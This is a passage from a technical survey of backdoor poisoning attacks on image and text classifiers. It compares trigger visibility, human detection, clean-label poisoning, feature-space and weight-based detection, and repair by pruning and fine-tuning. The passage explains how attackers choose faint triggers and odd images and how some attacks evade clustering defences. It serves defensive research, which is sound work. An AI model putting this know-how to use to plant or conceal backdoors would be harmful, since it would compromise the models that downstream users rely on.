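| BadNets | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 | 13 | 0.81 |
| Blend | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 | 230 | 0.19 |
| WaNet | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 | 47 | 0.17 |
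| BppAttack | 40.5 | 0.99 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 0.0002 | 25 | 0.02 (CIFAR-100) |

BppAttack has by far the faintest trigger as measured by PSNR. The square root of the MSE gives a typical change of about 1% of the brightness range for BppAttack, 3% for WaNet, 5% for the BadNets patch and 9% for Blend. The BadNets average is misleading because the patch leaves most pixels unchanged.

The measures disagree most about small patches. Suppose a patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a greyscale image and changes each by half the brightness range, while a faint haze changes every pixel by 1% of the range. The changes add up to 4.5 for the patch and 10.2 for the haze, which makes the patch look fainter. The largest single change is 0.5 for the patch and 0.01 for the haze, which makes the patch look fifty times stronger. PSNR is 26.6 for the patch and 40 for the haze, which also makes the patch look stronger.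 A person would almost certainly notice the patch first.

The same thing happens with the real triggers. Of the four in the table, the BadNets patch has the smallest sum of changes and the largest single change. Its LPIPS score is level with WaNet's. PSNR is also unreliable for warps, because it compares images pixel by pixel and counts a slightly shifted edge as an error even if nobody would see the shift. On Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets and WaNet have almost the same PSNR, 26.5 and 26.6.

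An attacker who wants to call a trigger invisible can therefore choose a measure that supports the claim. Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting both a pixel-level measure and a perceptual one, though they admit that all such measures are imperfect substitutes for human perception.

### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot poisoned images. They took 25 random images from a German traffic-sign data set and made 25 poisoned versions with each of five triggers. For each trigger, they mixed the poisoned images with the originals, and 40 people judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, giving 2,000 answers per trigger. Before judging the images, the participants learned how the attack worked and what to look for.

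Nguyen and Tran tested a patch, a blend, their own warp, a pattern of wavy stripes called SIG, and an imitation of a reflection in glass called ReFool. They reported how often each trigger fooled people. The table converts those figures to how often people were right.

| Trigger | Poisoned images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 92.6% |
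| Blend | 98.6% | 10.1% | 94.3% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 97.3% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Reflection (ReFool) | 97.7% | 13.1% | 92.3% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 61.4% | 17.4% | 72.0% |

The warp fooled people far more often than the other triggers. But Nguyen and Tran call it imperceptible in the paper's title and describe it as undetectable by humans, which is too strong, because participants answered correctly 72% of the time and guessing would give 50%. In the warped images that participants caught most often, a round sign was not quite round or a straight edge was slightly curved. Traffic signs have simple, familiar shapes, so the same warp may be harder to see on a photograph of a frog.

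The blended trigger did worst, although Chen and colleagues had hoped people would hardly notice it. The result depends on how strongly Nguyen and Tran blended the images, and their trained viewers were more likely to notice a trigger than someone who isn't expecting an attack. Nguyen and Tran also invented the attack that did best in their comparison.

Half of the images in the test were poisoned, which also made detection easier. Suppose an inspector with the same skill looked through 50,000 images, 150 of them poisoned. With warps, the inspector would catch about 92 of the 150 and wrongly flag about 8,700 clean images. With patches, the inspector would catch about 137 and wrongly flag about 3,000. On a second look at the flagged images, a patch would also be much easier to confirm than a slight bend in a sign, because the same square in the same place on many images is hard to explain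 innocently.

### What a faint trigger costs

At a poisoning rate of 5%, making the trigger faint seems to reduce the attack's success very little. BppAttack succeeded 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. WaNet succeeded at least 97% of the time on all four data sets, though it lowered normal accuracy on some of them. Faint triggers work less well when the attacker can poison only a few images.

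The next table shows attack success on ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues used a 2% rate for WaNet and BppAttack, because networks have trouble learning such faint triggers from fewer poisoned samples.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Blend | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
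| WaNet | 95.3% (at 2%) | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 69.5% (at 2%) | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

BadNets, which uses an easily visible patch, had the highest success rate on every data set. BppAttack, which has the faintest trigger, failed completely on two of them. Its success also depended more on which network the victim trained. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, BppAttack succeeded 59.5% of the time on VGG16 and 3.5% on ViT-Small, while BadNets reached 100% on both.

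Nguyen and Tran saw a similar effect when they weakened the warp. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the backdoor worked less often. They reason that barely warped images with the wrong label act like a small amount of label noise, which has little effect on training.

The published version of WaNet also assumes that the attacker controls training. In ordinary poisoned training, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. The backdoor still worked, but Neural Cleanse could detect it. This detection method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to a given class, and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. Adding the "noise" samples, which carry a different warp, stopped the network from learning these artefacts and let the model pass the test.

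With that training, Nguyen and Tran found the attack very stable. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 99.4% over eight random warps, with a spread of 0.2 points. Tajalli and colleagues evidently had a less reliable version, since their results for WaNet varied widely between random seeds. The trigger also worked in photographs. Nguyen and Tran showed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean ones correctly and gave the attacker's label to 96% of the warped ones.

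### A fainter trigger in training than at test time

Someone inspecting the training data never sees the images that the attacker will use later, so the attacker can poison the training set with a faint version of the trigger and activate the backdoor with a strong one.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tested a fainter trigger on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). They made the corner pixels slightly lighter or darker instead of replacing them with a black-and-white pattern. With the fainter pattern, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough, but the attack still succeeded with more than 300. Whenever the faint pattern worked on more than 20% of test images, applying the full-strength pattern at test time worked on nearly all of them.

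Three of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured use the same trick. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

| Attack | PSNR in training | PSNR at test time | Success at 0.3% poisoning | Success at 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 28.7 | 18.2 | 92.2% | 30.1% |
| Adap-Blend | 26.4 | 20.9 | 87.9% | 53.9% |
| Narcissus | 24.2 | 14.9 | 98.9% | 100% |

For Narcissus, a PSNR of 14.9 at test time corresponds to a typical change of 18% of the brightness range, twice that of Blend. Anyone who looked at such an image would see something was wrong, so the attack suits a system that processes images with no person watching. Reporting only the training figure makes the trigger seem much fainter than the one that activates the backdoor at test time.

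Adap-Patch fails at the higher poisoning rate, where it has more than sixteen times as many poisoned images. This probably isn't due to one unusual training run, since its success at 5% was also low on VGG16 (28.7%) and ViT-Small (23.4%). The good result at 0.3% was also consistent when Tajalli and colleagues retrained that version 14 times, with three different target classes, and success never fell below 71.5%. On CIFAR-100, however, the pattern reverses, with 3.0% success at the lower rate and 66.7% at the higher one. The reason is unclear, but the attack deliberately weakens the link between trigger and label, and a balance that works on one data set may fail on another.

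### Finding images with the wrong label

A dirty-label attack leaves mislabelled examples in the training data, such as a picture of a lorry labelled "bird", however faint the trigger is. An inspector can find such examples without reading every label.

Turner and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on just 1,024 images known to be clean. They used it to sort a CIFAR-10 training set, in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, by loss, which is high when the classifier gives an image's label a low probability. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned. A random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

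This crude method missed about 80 of the 100. But an inspector only has to find a few to know that something is wrong, and the mistakes were obvious once someone looked. The trigger's visibility made no difference, because the classifier had not been trained on images with the trigger and was responding to the label.

### Why a network ignores a trigger on correctly labelled images

A clean-label attack avoids wrong labels by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues first added the *BadNets* pattern to images of the target class and changed nothing else. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the class, or 1,250 images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With wrong labels, the attack had needed only about 75 images.

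The reason lies in how training moves the weights. Suppose a network gives the listed label of an image the probability $p$. With the usual loss, $\ell = -\log p$, the push that this image gives to the score $z$ of its listed label is:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

If the network already recognises a dog with 98% confidence, a triggered picture of that dog labelled "dog" leaves an error of only 0.02 for training to correct. If the picture is labelled "bird" and the network gives "bird" a probability of 2%, the error is 0.98, or 49 times as large. The correctly labelled picture therefore does little to teach the network the trigger.

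Turner and colleagues concluded that the attacker should make the dog harder to recognise, and they did this in two ways. One used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces synthetic images, to shift a picture part of the way towards another class. The other added an adversarial perturbation aimed at a separate network they had already trained. In both cases, they then added the trigger and kept the true label.

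With adversarial perturbations, 75 poisoned images gave more than 50% success for half of the target classes. These perturbations worked better than the GAN images, especially when the changes were large. Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN images were merely blurry, so the network could classify them with only a weak association between the trigger and the label. That association, they think, was too weak to override the features of a sharp test image from another class. The adversarial images contained features of a wrong class, so the network had to learn to follow the trigger despite them. An experiment with random noise fits this explanation. A little noise strengthened the attack by obscuring the image, while a lot of noise erased the image's features and weakened the attack.

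They also checked directly whether the network relied on the trigger. During training, its loss on the poisoned images was as low as on clean ones, or lower. Its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout, so the network had hardly learned to recognise them by their content.

Hiding the trigger and the wrong label limits the attack in several ways. Stronger perturbations raise success but make the label less believable. Turner and colleagues limited them to a level at which every image they inspected still matched its label, though they relied on their own judgement and did not test it on other people. Many developers also flip and crop images at random during training to add variety, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless. A version with the pattern in all four corners still worked, and the added variety made it more effective. The full attack, with a faint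 trigger and adversarial perturbations, needed at least 300 poisoned images.

Accuracy on clean images did not visibly drop, except when Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class. The network then got every clean test image of that class wrong because it had come to depend on the trigger. Average accuracy can obscure this kind of damage to a single class.

### Choosing better images and better patterns

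Some pictures are hard to recognise even before anyone tampers with them. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who supplies the images for one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's network. For example, the attacker might be the only supplier of photographs of a plant that grows in one region.

They used a network that someone else had trained on other data to find images unlike the rest of their class. These images are harder to learn, so the victim's network is more likely to use the trigger. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. Five per cent of the target class is 250 images, or 0.5% of the whole training set.

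| Trigger | Random images, 5% of class | Odd images, 5% of class | Random images, 20% of class | Odd images, 20% of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 30.8% | 90.0% | 78.3% | 99.3% |
| Blend | 28.9% | 47.7% | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 50.3% | 81.7% | 78.5% | 90.5% |

Choosing the right 250 images to poison raised the patch trigger's success rate more than quadrupling the number of randomly chosen images. The blended trigger gained less, and its success rate stayed below 70% even with a fifth of the class poisoned.

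The random patch results are also much better than those of Turner and colleagues, which usually stayed below 50% even though they poisoned a larger share of the class. The two groups trained their networks differently, so how strongly a network tends to ignore the trigger depends on the set-up.

A search for high-loss images might flag odd images and those with adversarial perturbations, since a clean classifier may also have a high loss on them. But an inspector will see, for example, a strange-looking dog correctly labelled "dog", and most data sets contain many such images.

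Narcissus improves the trigger pattern rather than the choice of images to poison. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it uses unrelated images to construct a perturbation that succeeds at a low poisoning rate. In Tajalli and colleagues' experiments, poisoning only 150 correctly labelled images, a rate of 0.3%, gave an attack success rate of 98.9% on CIFAR-10. At the same poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 99.0% on Tiny-ImageNet but only 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette.

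In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest why an optimised pattern might need so few samples. They call a trigger positive if it already pushes a clean network towards the target label, neutral if it has no effect, and negative if it pushes the network away from that label. A positive trigger strengthens an association that the network would form anyway, whereas the network has to learn the association from scratch for a neutral trigger, such as a square in the corner.

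Huang and colleagues note that a positive trigger can occasionally fool some networks that have never seen poisoned data. Part of such a trigger's attack success rate may therefore come from an ordinary adversarial effect rather than the backdoor. Applying the same full-strength trigger to a clean model would show how large that part is.

### Poisoned samples inside the network

An inspector can also examine how a trained network represents the images. The layer just before the output turns each image into a list of numbers (512 in ResNet18), and images that the network treats as similar end up close together in this feature space. With a dirty-label backdoor, the class "bird" contains real birds, which the network classifies by their appearance, and lorries and frogs, which it classifies by the trigger. The two groups often form separate clusters, and a method called activation clustering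 looks for classes that split in two this way.

Tajalli and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group, clean or poisoned, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other group. Its score is:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average silhouette score is near 1 if the groups are far apart and near 0 if they overlap. The silhouette columns below describe poisoned training images on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how far the trigger moves the features of *test* images along the directions that best separate clean and triggered images. The lower rate is 0.3%, or 2% for WaNet and BppAttack.

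| Attack | PSNR in training | Silhouette, 5% poisoned | Silhouette, lower rate | Shift of test images, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.8 | 0.507 | 0.355 | 2.54 |
| Blend | 21.0 | 0.473 | 0.276 | 2.08 |
| WaNet | 31.5 | 0.382 | 0.378 | 1.62 |
| BppAttack | 40.5 | 0.500 | 0.371 | 0.95 |
| Adap-Patch | 28.7 | 0.254 | 0.050 | 1.91 |
| Adap-Blend | 26.4 | 0.231 | 0.149 | 2.10 |
| Narcissus | 24.2 | 0.491 | −0.007 | 1.90 |

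BppAttack changes an image so little that hardly anyone would notice, yet at a 5% poisoning rate its poisoned images are separated from clean ones inside the network almost exactly as much as images with a BadNets patch. This makes sense because the network has to distinguish a frog image with the trigger from an ordinary one to give it a different label, however small the difference in pixels.

Xu and colleagues say that invisible triggers can be more noticeable in feature space than visible ones. They guess that a trigger that changes few pixel values needs more influential features to work. This pattern may hold for particular attacks, but it doesn't look like a general rule. Across all 76 of their backdoored ResNet18 models, Tajalli and colleagues found an average rank correlation of −0.11 between measures of image change and measures of feature separation. The plausible range ran from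 −0.41 to 0.24, so an inspector can infer very little from a trigger's visibility about how well its samples are hidden inside the network.

The evidence conflicts on whether feature-space defences can detect WaNet. Nguyen and Tran tested it against spectral signatures, a method that finds the direction in feature space along which the samples vary most and looks for poisoned samples at one end. With 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, the two groups overlapped completely. But the silhouette scores show considerable separation, and Xu and colleagues report that other feature-space defences detect WaNet.

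These results can both be right. Tajalli and colleagues observed that WaNet's poisoned samples break up according to their original class, with warped frogs in one place and warped lorries in another. No single direction need separate all these fragments from the clean images. The silhouette score treats them as one loose group, which may also understate the separation. To allow for this, Tajalli and colleagues compared each fragment with the genuine target class:

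$$\mathrm{DBI}_p = \frac{S(B) + S(P_p)}{M(B, P_p)}$$

Here $B$ is the set of genuine target images, $P_p$ the poisoned images from original class $p$, $S$ the average distance of a group's members from its centre, and $M$ the distance between the two centres. A low value means that the groups are compact and far apart. Averaged over the original classes at 5% poisoning, the new score is 0.641 for WaNet and 0.738 for Blend, so WaNet looks easier to separate than Blend, whereas the silhouette score ranked them in the opposite order. The difference is small, though. Both scores were computed on a two-dimensional map of the features, and in a later check, redrawing the map alone changed the new score by 12% to 14% on most data sets.

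Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are designed to evade this kind of detection. Besides keeping some correct labels, they vary the trigger during training and make it weaker than the one used at test time. This worked for Adap-Patch at the 0.3% rate, where the backdoor succeeded 92.2% of the time and the silhouette score was only 0.050. In the repeated runs the score stayed between 0.02 and 0.20, well below 0.37, the lowest value for the four simpler attacks. The low score at 5% is weaker evidence of evasion because the backdoor mostly failed there, and a network that ignores the trigger will place triggered images among the clean ones. Adap-Patch also sacrifices invisibility for this result, because a person can see its patches, as Xu and colleagues point out.

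A researcher needs to know which samples are poisoned to compute any of these scores. A defender has to find the groups without that knowledge, which is harder when the poisoned samples are a tiny fraction of the class.

The last column of the table shows that Adap-Patch and Narcissus are still exposed at test time. Their poisoned training images blend in almost perfectly at the lower rate, but their test images move about as far as Blend's and much further than BppAttack's. The trigger is faint in the training images and strong in the test images, so a defender who finds nothing in the training set might still catch the attack by monitoring the features of incoming images.

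## What poisoned training does to the weights

Whether someone can find a backdoor in a finished model's weights depends on how poisoned samples change those weights during training.

### One training step on a mixed batch

The layers of an image classifier consist of channels, which many papers call neurons. Each channel has its own filter and responds where the filter matches. The last layer combines these responses into a score for each class. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write the score of class $k$ as $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the list of responses, $w_k$ holds the weights for that class and $b_k$ is a constant. With the usual loss, one training step on a batch of $B$ images changes the weights by:

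$$\Delta w_k = \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(\mathbb{1}[y_i = k] - p_{i,k}\big)\,h_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $p_{i,k}$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$ for image $i$. The term $\mathbb{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 if the image's listed label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. Each image strengthens the links from its active channels to its listed label and weakens their links to other labels.

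Suppose a network tells birds from frogs with two channels. The shape channel outputs 1 for a bird and −1 for a frog, and the corner channel outputs 1 if the image has a white patch in its corner and 0 if it doesn't. The score for "bird" is

$$s = a \cdot \text{shape} + c \cdot \text{corner}$$

and the probability of "bird" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Partway through training, $a = 4$ and $c = 0$. The network labels every clean image correctly with 98.2% confidence and ignores the patch.

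The next batch has 99 clean images and one frog with the patch and the label "bird". The error is 0.018 on each clean image and 0.982 on the poisoned frog. The pushes on the two weights, before dividing by the batch size, are:

| Weight | From 99 clean images | From the poisoned frog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, $a$ | +1.78 | −0.98 | +0.80 |
| Corner, $c$ | 0 | +0.98 | +0.98 |

No clean image has a patch, so nothing opposes the rise in $c$. After enough such steps, $c$ passes 4 and the network starts to classify patched frogs as birds. At $c = 8$ it does so with 98.2% confidence, and the poisoned frog hardly affects $a$ any more.

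Until then, the poisoned frog cancels more than half of the push towards recognising shapes. If the network could not detect the patch, the cancelling would continue, and the pushes on $a$ would balance once clean images reached 99% confidence.

### Why a few channels can carry the shortcut

The corner channel's filter also changes. If the channel multiplies the corner's brightness by $v$, a training step changes $v$ in proportion to $c$ and $c$ in proportion to $v$, so as either grows, the other grows faster.

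Several channels may respond slightly to the patch when training starts. In a simplified linear network they all grow at the same rate, so a channel that starts with three times as strong a response and three times as strong a link to the target as another keeps both ratios. Its contribution to the score is the product of response and link, so it contributes nine times as much. Once the loss on the poisoned samples is low, training does little to strengthen the other channels.

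This account is plausible but unproven for ResNet18, where many layers interact and clean images also change the filters. Because of such shortcuts, networks tend to learn a backdoor much faster than the normal task. Xu and colleagues describe a defence that uses this difference, treating training samples as suspicious if their loss falls unusually fast.

### Measuring a channel's part in the backdoor

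Trigger-activated change measures how much a channel's output moves when someone adds the trigger to an image. If $f_k(x)$ is the grid of numbers that channel $k$ outputs for image $x$, then for $n$ clean images:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\| f_k(T(x_i)) - f_k(x_i)\big\|_2$$

Iwahana and colleagues keep the sign of the change instead of taking its size, so a channel that the trigger suppresses gets a negative value. Either way, the calculation requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have.

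The channel Lipschitz bound requires only the weights. It is a number $L_k$ for which the following holds for any two inputs $u$ and $u'$ to the channel:

$$\|f_k(u) - f_k(u')\|_2 \le L_k \, \|u - u'\|_2$$

A channel with a high bound can turn a small change in its input into a large change in its output. For a channel that simply multiplies its inputs by weights $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and adds the results, the smallest such number is the length of the weight list:

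$$L_k = \sqrt{q_1^2 + q_2^2 + \dots}$$

Convolutional channels need a longer calculation because they reuse the same filter at many positions.

In the bird and frog network, suppose the shape channel reads two pixels with weights 3 and 4, so its bound is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. The corner channel reads one pixel with weight $v$, so its bound is $v$. The patch raises that pixel from 0 to 1. Two versions of the network have exactly the same backdoor:

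| | $v = 1$ and $c = 8$ | $v = 8$ and $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that a frog with the patch is a bird | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Trigger-activated change, shape channel | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger-activated change, corner channel | 1 | 8 |
| Lipschitz bound, shape channel | 5 | 5 |
| Lipschitz bound, corner channel | 1 | 8 |

Trigger-activated change identifies the corner channel in both versions, but the Lipschitz bound identifies it only when $v = 8$. When $v = 1$, deleting the channel with the highest bound would destroy the network's ability to recognise shapes and leave the backdoor in place.

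### Faint triggers and prominent channels

Xu and colleagues used 12 attacks and 17 defences to test whether hiding a trigger in the image also hides it in the weights. They measured trigger-activated change in 512 channels near the end of ResNet18. The values were substantially higher in backdoored models than in clean ones, and some channels stood out. This was also true of attacks with faint triggers, such as WaNet.

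Their conjecture that fainter triggers need more influential features would help explain this, and it is reasonable given how Lipschitz bounds work. If a channel has to change by a fixed amount before the network switches to the target label, a trigger half as large needs twice the amplification between the image and that channel.

Measurements by Tajalli and colleagues partly test this. The table shows four ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, all with attack success rates above 98%. The size of the image change is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the channel change is the largest trigger-activated change in the final convolutional layer.

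| Trigger | Image change | Largest channel change | Channel change divided by image change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.84 | 3.90 | 1.4 |
| Blend | 4.92 | 3.05 | 0.6 |
| WaNet | 1.42 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| BppAttack | 0.53 | 8.50 | 16 |

By this rough measure, the network amplified BppAttack's trigger 26 times as much as Blend's. A trigger this faint needs some extra amplification to work. But WaNet and BppAttack also caused larger channel changes in absolute terms than BadNets and Blend on all four data sets at this poisoning rate.

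That supports the conjecture, but differences in training could have caused the larger changes. BadNets and Blend only add poisoned data, whereas the attacker controls the training process in WaNet and BppAttack. The pattern is also less consistent at lower poisoning rates. On Tiny-ImageNet at 0.3%, BadNets had a larger channel change than WaNet (38.9 against 30.1). An experiment that varied the strength of a single trigger and kept the training fixed would test the conjecture better.

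Across all 76 backdoored ResNet18 models, fainter triggers tended to go with larger traces in the weights and channels, with an average rank correlation of −0.24. When Tajalli and colleagues accounted for the dependence between models with the same attack, the plausible range was −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship.

### Reading a backdoor from the weights alone

The same study gives the highest channel Lipschitz bound in each model. These are the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet18, where the lower poisoning rate is 0.3%, or 2% for WaNet and BppAttack.

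| Model | Bound at 5% poisoning | Bound at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.09 | 6.09 |
| BadNets | 6.59 | 7.99 |
| Blend | 6.49 | 5.76 |
| WaNet | 6.33 | 7.68 |
| BppAttack | 9.42 | 7.38 |
| Adap-Patch | 10.7 | 9.91 |
| Adap-Blend | 5.60 | 7.70 |
| DFST | 6.16 | 6.37 |
| Narcissus | 7.37 | 6.88 |

The model with Blend at 0.3% scores below the clean model, although its backdoor worked 94.8% of the time. The model with BadNets at 5% scores only 0.5 above the clean model. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of the attacks with different random seeds, the bound typically varied by about 17%, or 1.0 for a model that scores 6.09. Retraining also changed the order of the attacks almost completely.

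Even the comparison with BppAttack's 9.42, which looks more suspicious, is weak when it rests on one model of each kind. If both models vary by 17%, the gap between them is only about 1.8 times their combined spread.

Still, poisoned training seems to raise the bound more often than not. Of the 64 models with these eight attacks across the four data sets, 50 have a higher bound than the clean model for the same data set, 13 have a lower one, and one ties. But no threshold separates backdoored models from clean ones. An inspector would also need a separate reference for each architecture, because a clean VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 has a bound of 7.75, higher than 12 of the 16 backdoored ResNet18 models in the table.

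The toy network suggests why the bound is unreliable: amplification can build up over many layers, so no single channel has to look extreme. If BppAttack needs 26 times as much amplification as Blend and a network spreads the difference evenly over 18 layers, each layer has to amplify only about 20% more.

Tajalli and colleagues also combined the two measures by dividing a channel's trigger-activated change in the backdoored model by its value in a clean model, then multiplying the result by the channel's Lipschitz bound. At 5% poisoning, the average for the final convolutional layer was 21.0 for BppAttack, 16.2 for BadNets, 9.3 for WaNet and 3.7 for Blend, and the order was the same for every seed and target class they tried. The combined measure is useful for researchers, but computing it requires both the trigger and a clean copy of the model.

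Other tests separate backdoored models from clean ones better by asking how easily the model can be pushed towards each label. Iwahana and colleagues look for the smallest shift $s_k$ in the last list of responses that makes the model assign every clean image to class $k$:

$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(h_i + s_k) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

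The constraint requires class $k$ to score at least as high as every other class on every image. Poisoned training teaches the network to assign images of every kind to the target class. This should bring that class's boundary closer to the others and make its shift unusually short.

They computed the shift for each class and measured its distance from the average in standard deviations. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the shortest shift was 1.48 standard deviations below average. In models with six different backdoors, the shift for the attacker's class was between 2.35 and 2.92 below. (With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 3 below.) The method also picked the right class for all six attacks on traffic signs and on Tiny-ImageNet. But the threshold depends on the data set. The shortest shift in the clean Tiny-ImageNet model was 2.45 standard deviations below average, so the CIFAR-10 threshold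 of 2 would have wrongly flagged it as a backdoor.

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests text classifiers for backdoors by changing their weights. The triggers were features such as writing style or sentence structure, so there was no fixed word to search for. Zeng and colleagues argue that the neurons responsible for a backdoor are usually inactive on clean text, but that a suitable small change to the weights can activate them.

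One detection method changes the weights in one attention layer until the model gives a suspect label to a few clean texts, then tests the altered model on other texts. If nearly all of them get the suspect label with similar confidence, the small change has probably activated a general rule that was already in the model. In tests on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models, the method's reported average F1 score was above 0.95, where 1 would mean no missed backdoors and no false alarms. Weaker backdoors were harder to detect. When the attack success rate fell to 82%, the method caught 80% of the backdoored models.

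An attacker who controls training can spread the backdoor's trace in the weights over more channels, enough that the model's Lipschitz bound is lower than a clean model's.

### Repair by pruning

Pruning means setting the weights of selected channels to zero. To test how well it could work if the trigger were known, Xu and colleagues measured how much the trigger changed each channel's activation (its "trigger-activated change") and pruned the channels above a threshold. For each of ten attacks, they found a threshold at which the backdoor mostly failed and accuracy on clean images stayed high.

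A real defender has to guess which channels to remove. Fine-pruning removes channels that stay inactive on clean images, as the corner channel does in the toy network, and then trains the rest a little further. Channel-Lipschitz pruning removes channels with unusually high Lipschitz bounds and needs no images. Adversarial neuron pruning disturbs the weights to find which channels can trigger errors. Reconstructive neuron pruning makes the model unlearn clean images and then recover, which exposes channels that are unnecessary for the normal task.

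The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for channel-Lipschitz pruning on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. The label-consistent attack is from Turner and colleagues.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.1% | 89.0% | 100% | 49.0% |
| Blend | 94.4% | 90.3% | 100% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 93.6% | 91.5% | 99.4% | 2.1% |
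| BppAttack | 94.2% | 93.4% | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| Label-consistent | 94.3% | 91.0% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Narcissus | 93.6% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| Adap-Blend | 92.7% | 92.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The faint triggers of WaNet and BppAttack did not protect their backdoors. The attacks that survived, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, have triggers that are easy to see at test time. Narcissus may survive because its trigger uses features the network already associates with the target class, which would leave fewer backdoor-specific channels to remove.

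Xu and colleagues count an attack as defeated if its success rate is below 60%. Pruning defeated BadNets by that standard, leaving it with a 49% success rate, but a backdoor that works that often is still a serious problem. Pruning also lowered accuracy by about 4 points for BadNets and Blend, far more than poisoning with BadNets usually does.

Iwahana and colleagues tested several of the same methods and sometimes got the opposite result. The middle column of the next table comes from Xu and colleagues, who poisoned 5% of the data, and the last column comes from Iwahana and colleagues, who poisoned 10%.

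| Repair method, attack and data set | Attack success after repair, 5% poisoned | Attack success after repair, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning, WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 91.1% |
| Fine-pruning, Blend, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 14.0% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning, WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 87.8% |

In Iwahana and colleagues' version of the WaNet test, channel-Lipschitz pruning also reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 10.2%. There were ten classes and the attack success rate was 100%, which suggests that the model was giving almost every image the attacker's label. Pruning had removed channels that the normal task needed, much as it would in the toy network with $v = 1$.

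The two groups differed in more than the poisoning rate. Iwahana and colleagues trained for half as long with a step size ten times as large, and generally gave the defences more clean images. Higher poisoning rates can't be the whole explanation, because fine-pruning worked *better* against Blend in their test. A single table of pruning results is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on a model trained differently.

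### Repair by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of clean images, but it can fail to remove a backdoor. In the toy network, the corner channel outputs 0 on every clean image, so clean images don't change the weight $c$ that links the channel to "bird".

Xu and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning with 1% of the training set, the attack success rate was still 99.6% for Blend and 98.7% for Adap-Blend. It fell to 44.0% for BadNets, 3.4% for BppAttack and 1.0% for WaNet. These differences may arise because clean photographs also activate the channels that detect WaNet's slight warp or BppAttack's coarser palette, so training on clean images changes those channels too.

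Stronger methods put more pressure on the whole network. FT-SAM uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work after a small disturbance $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(F_{\theta+\epsilon}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights, by at most $\rho$, instead of the images. According to Xu and colleagues, the method shrinks unusually large weights, which backdoors often rely on.

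| Attack, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after FT-SAM | Attack success after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.1% | 92.0% | 2.8% |
| Blend | 94.4% | 92.5% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 93.6% | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| BppAttack | 94.2% | 91.4% | 1.0% |
| Label-consistent | 94.3% | 91.5% | 1.9% |
| Narcissus | 93.6% | 91.8% | 24.0% |
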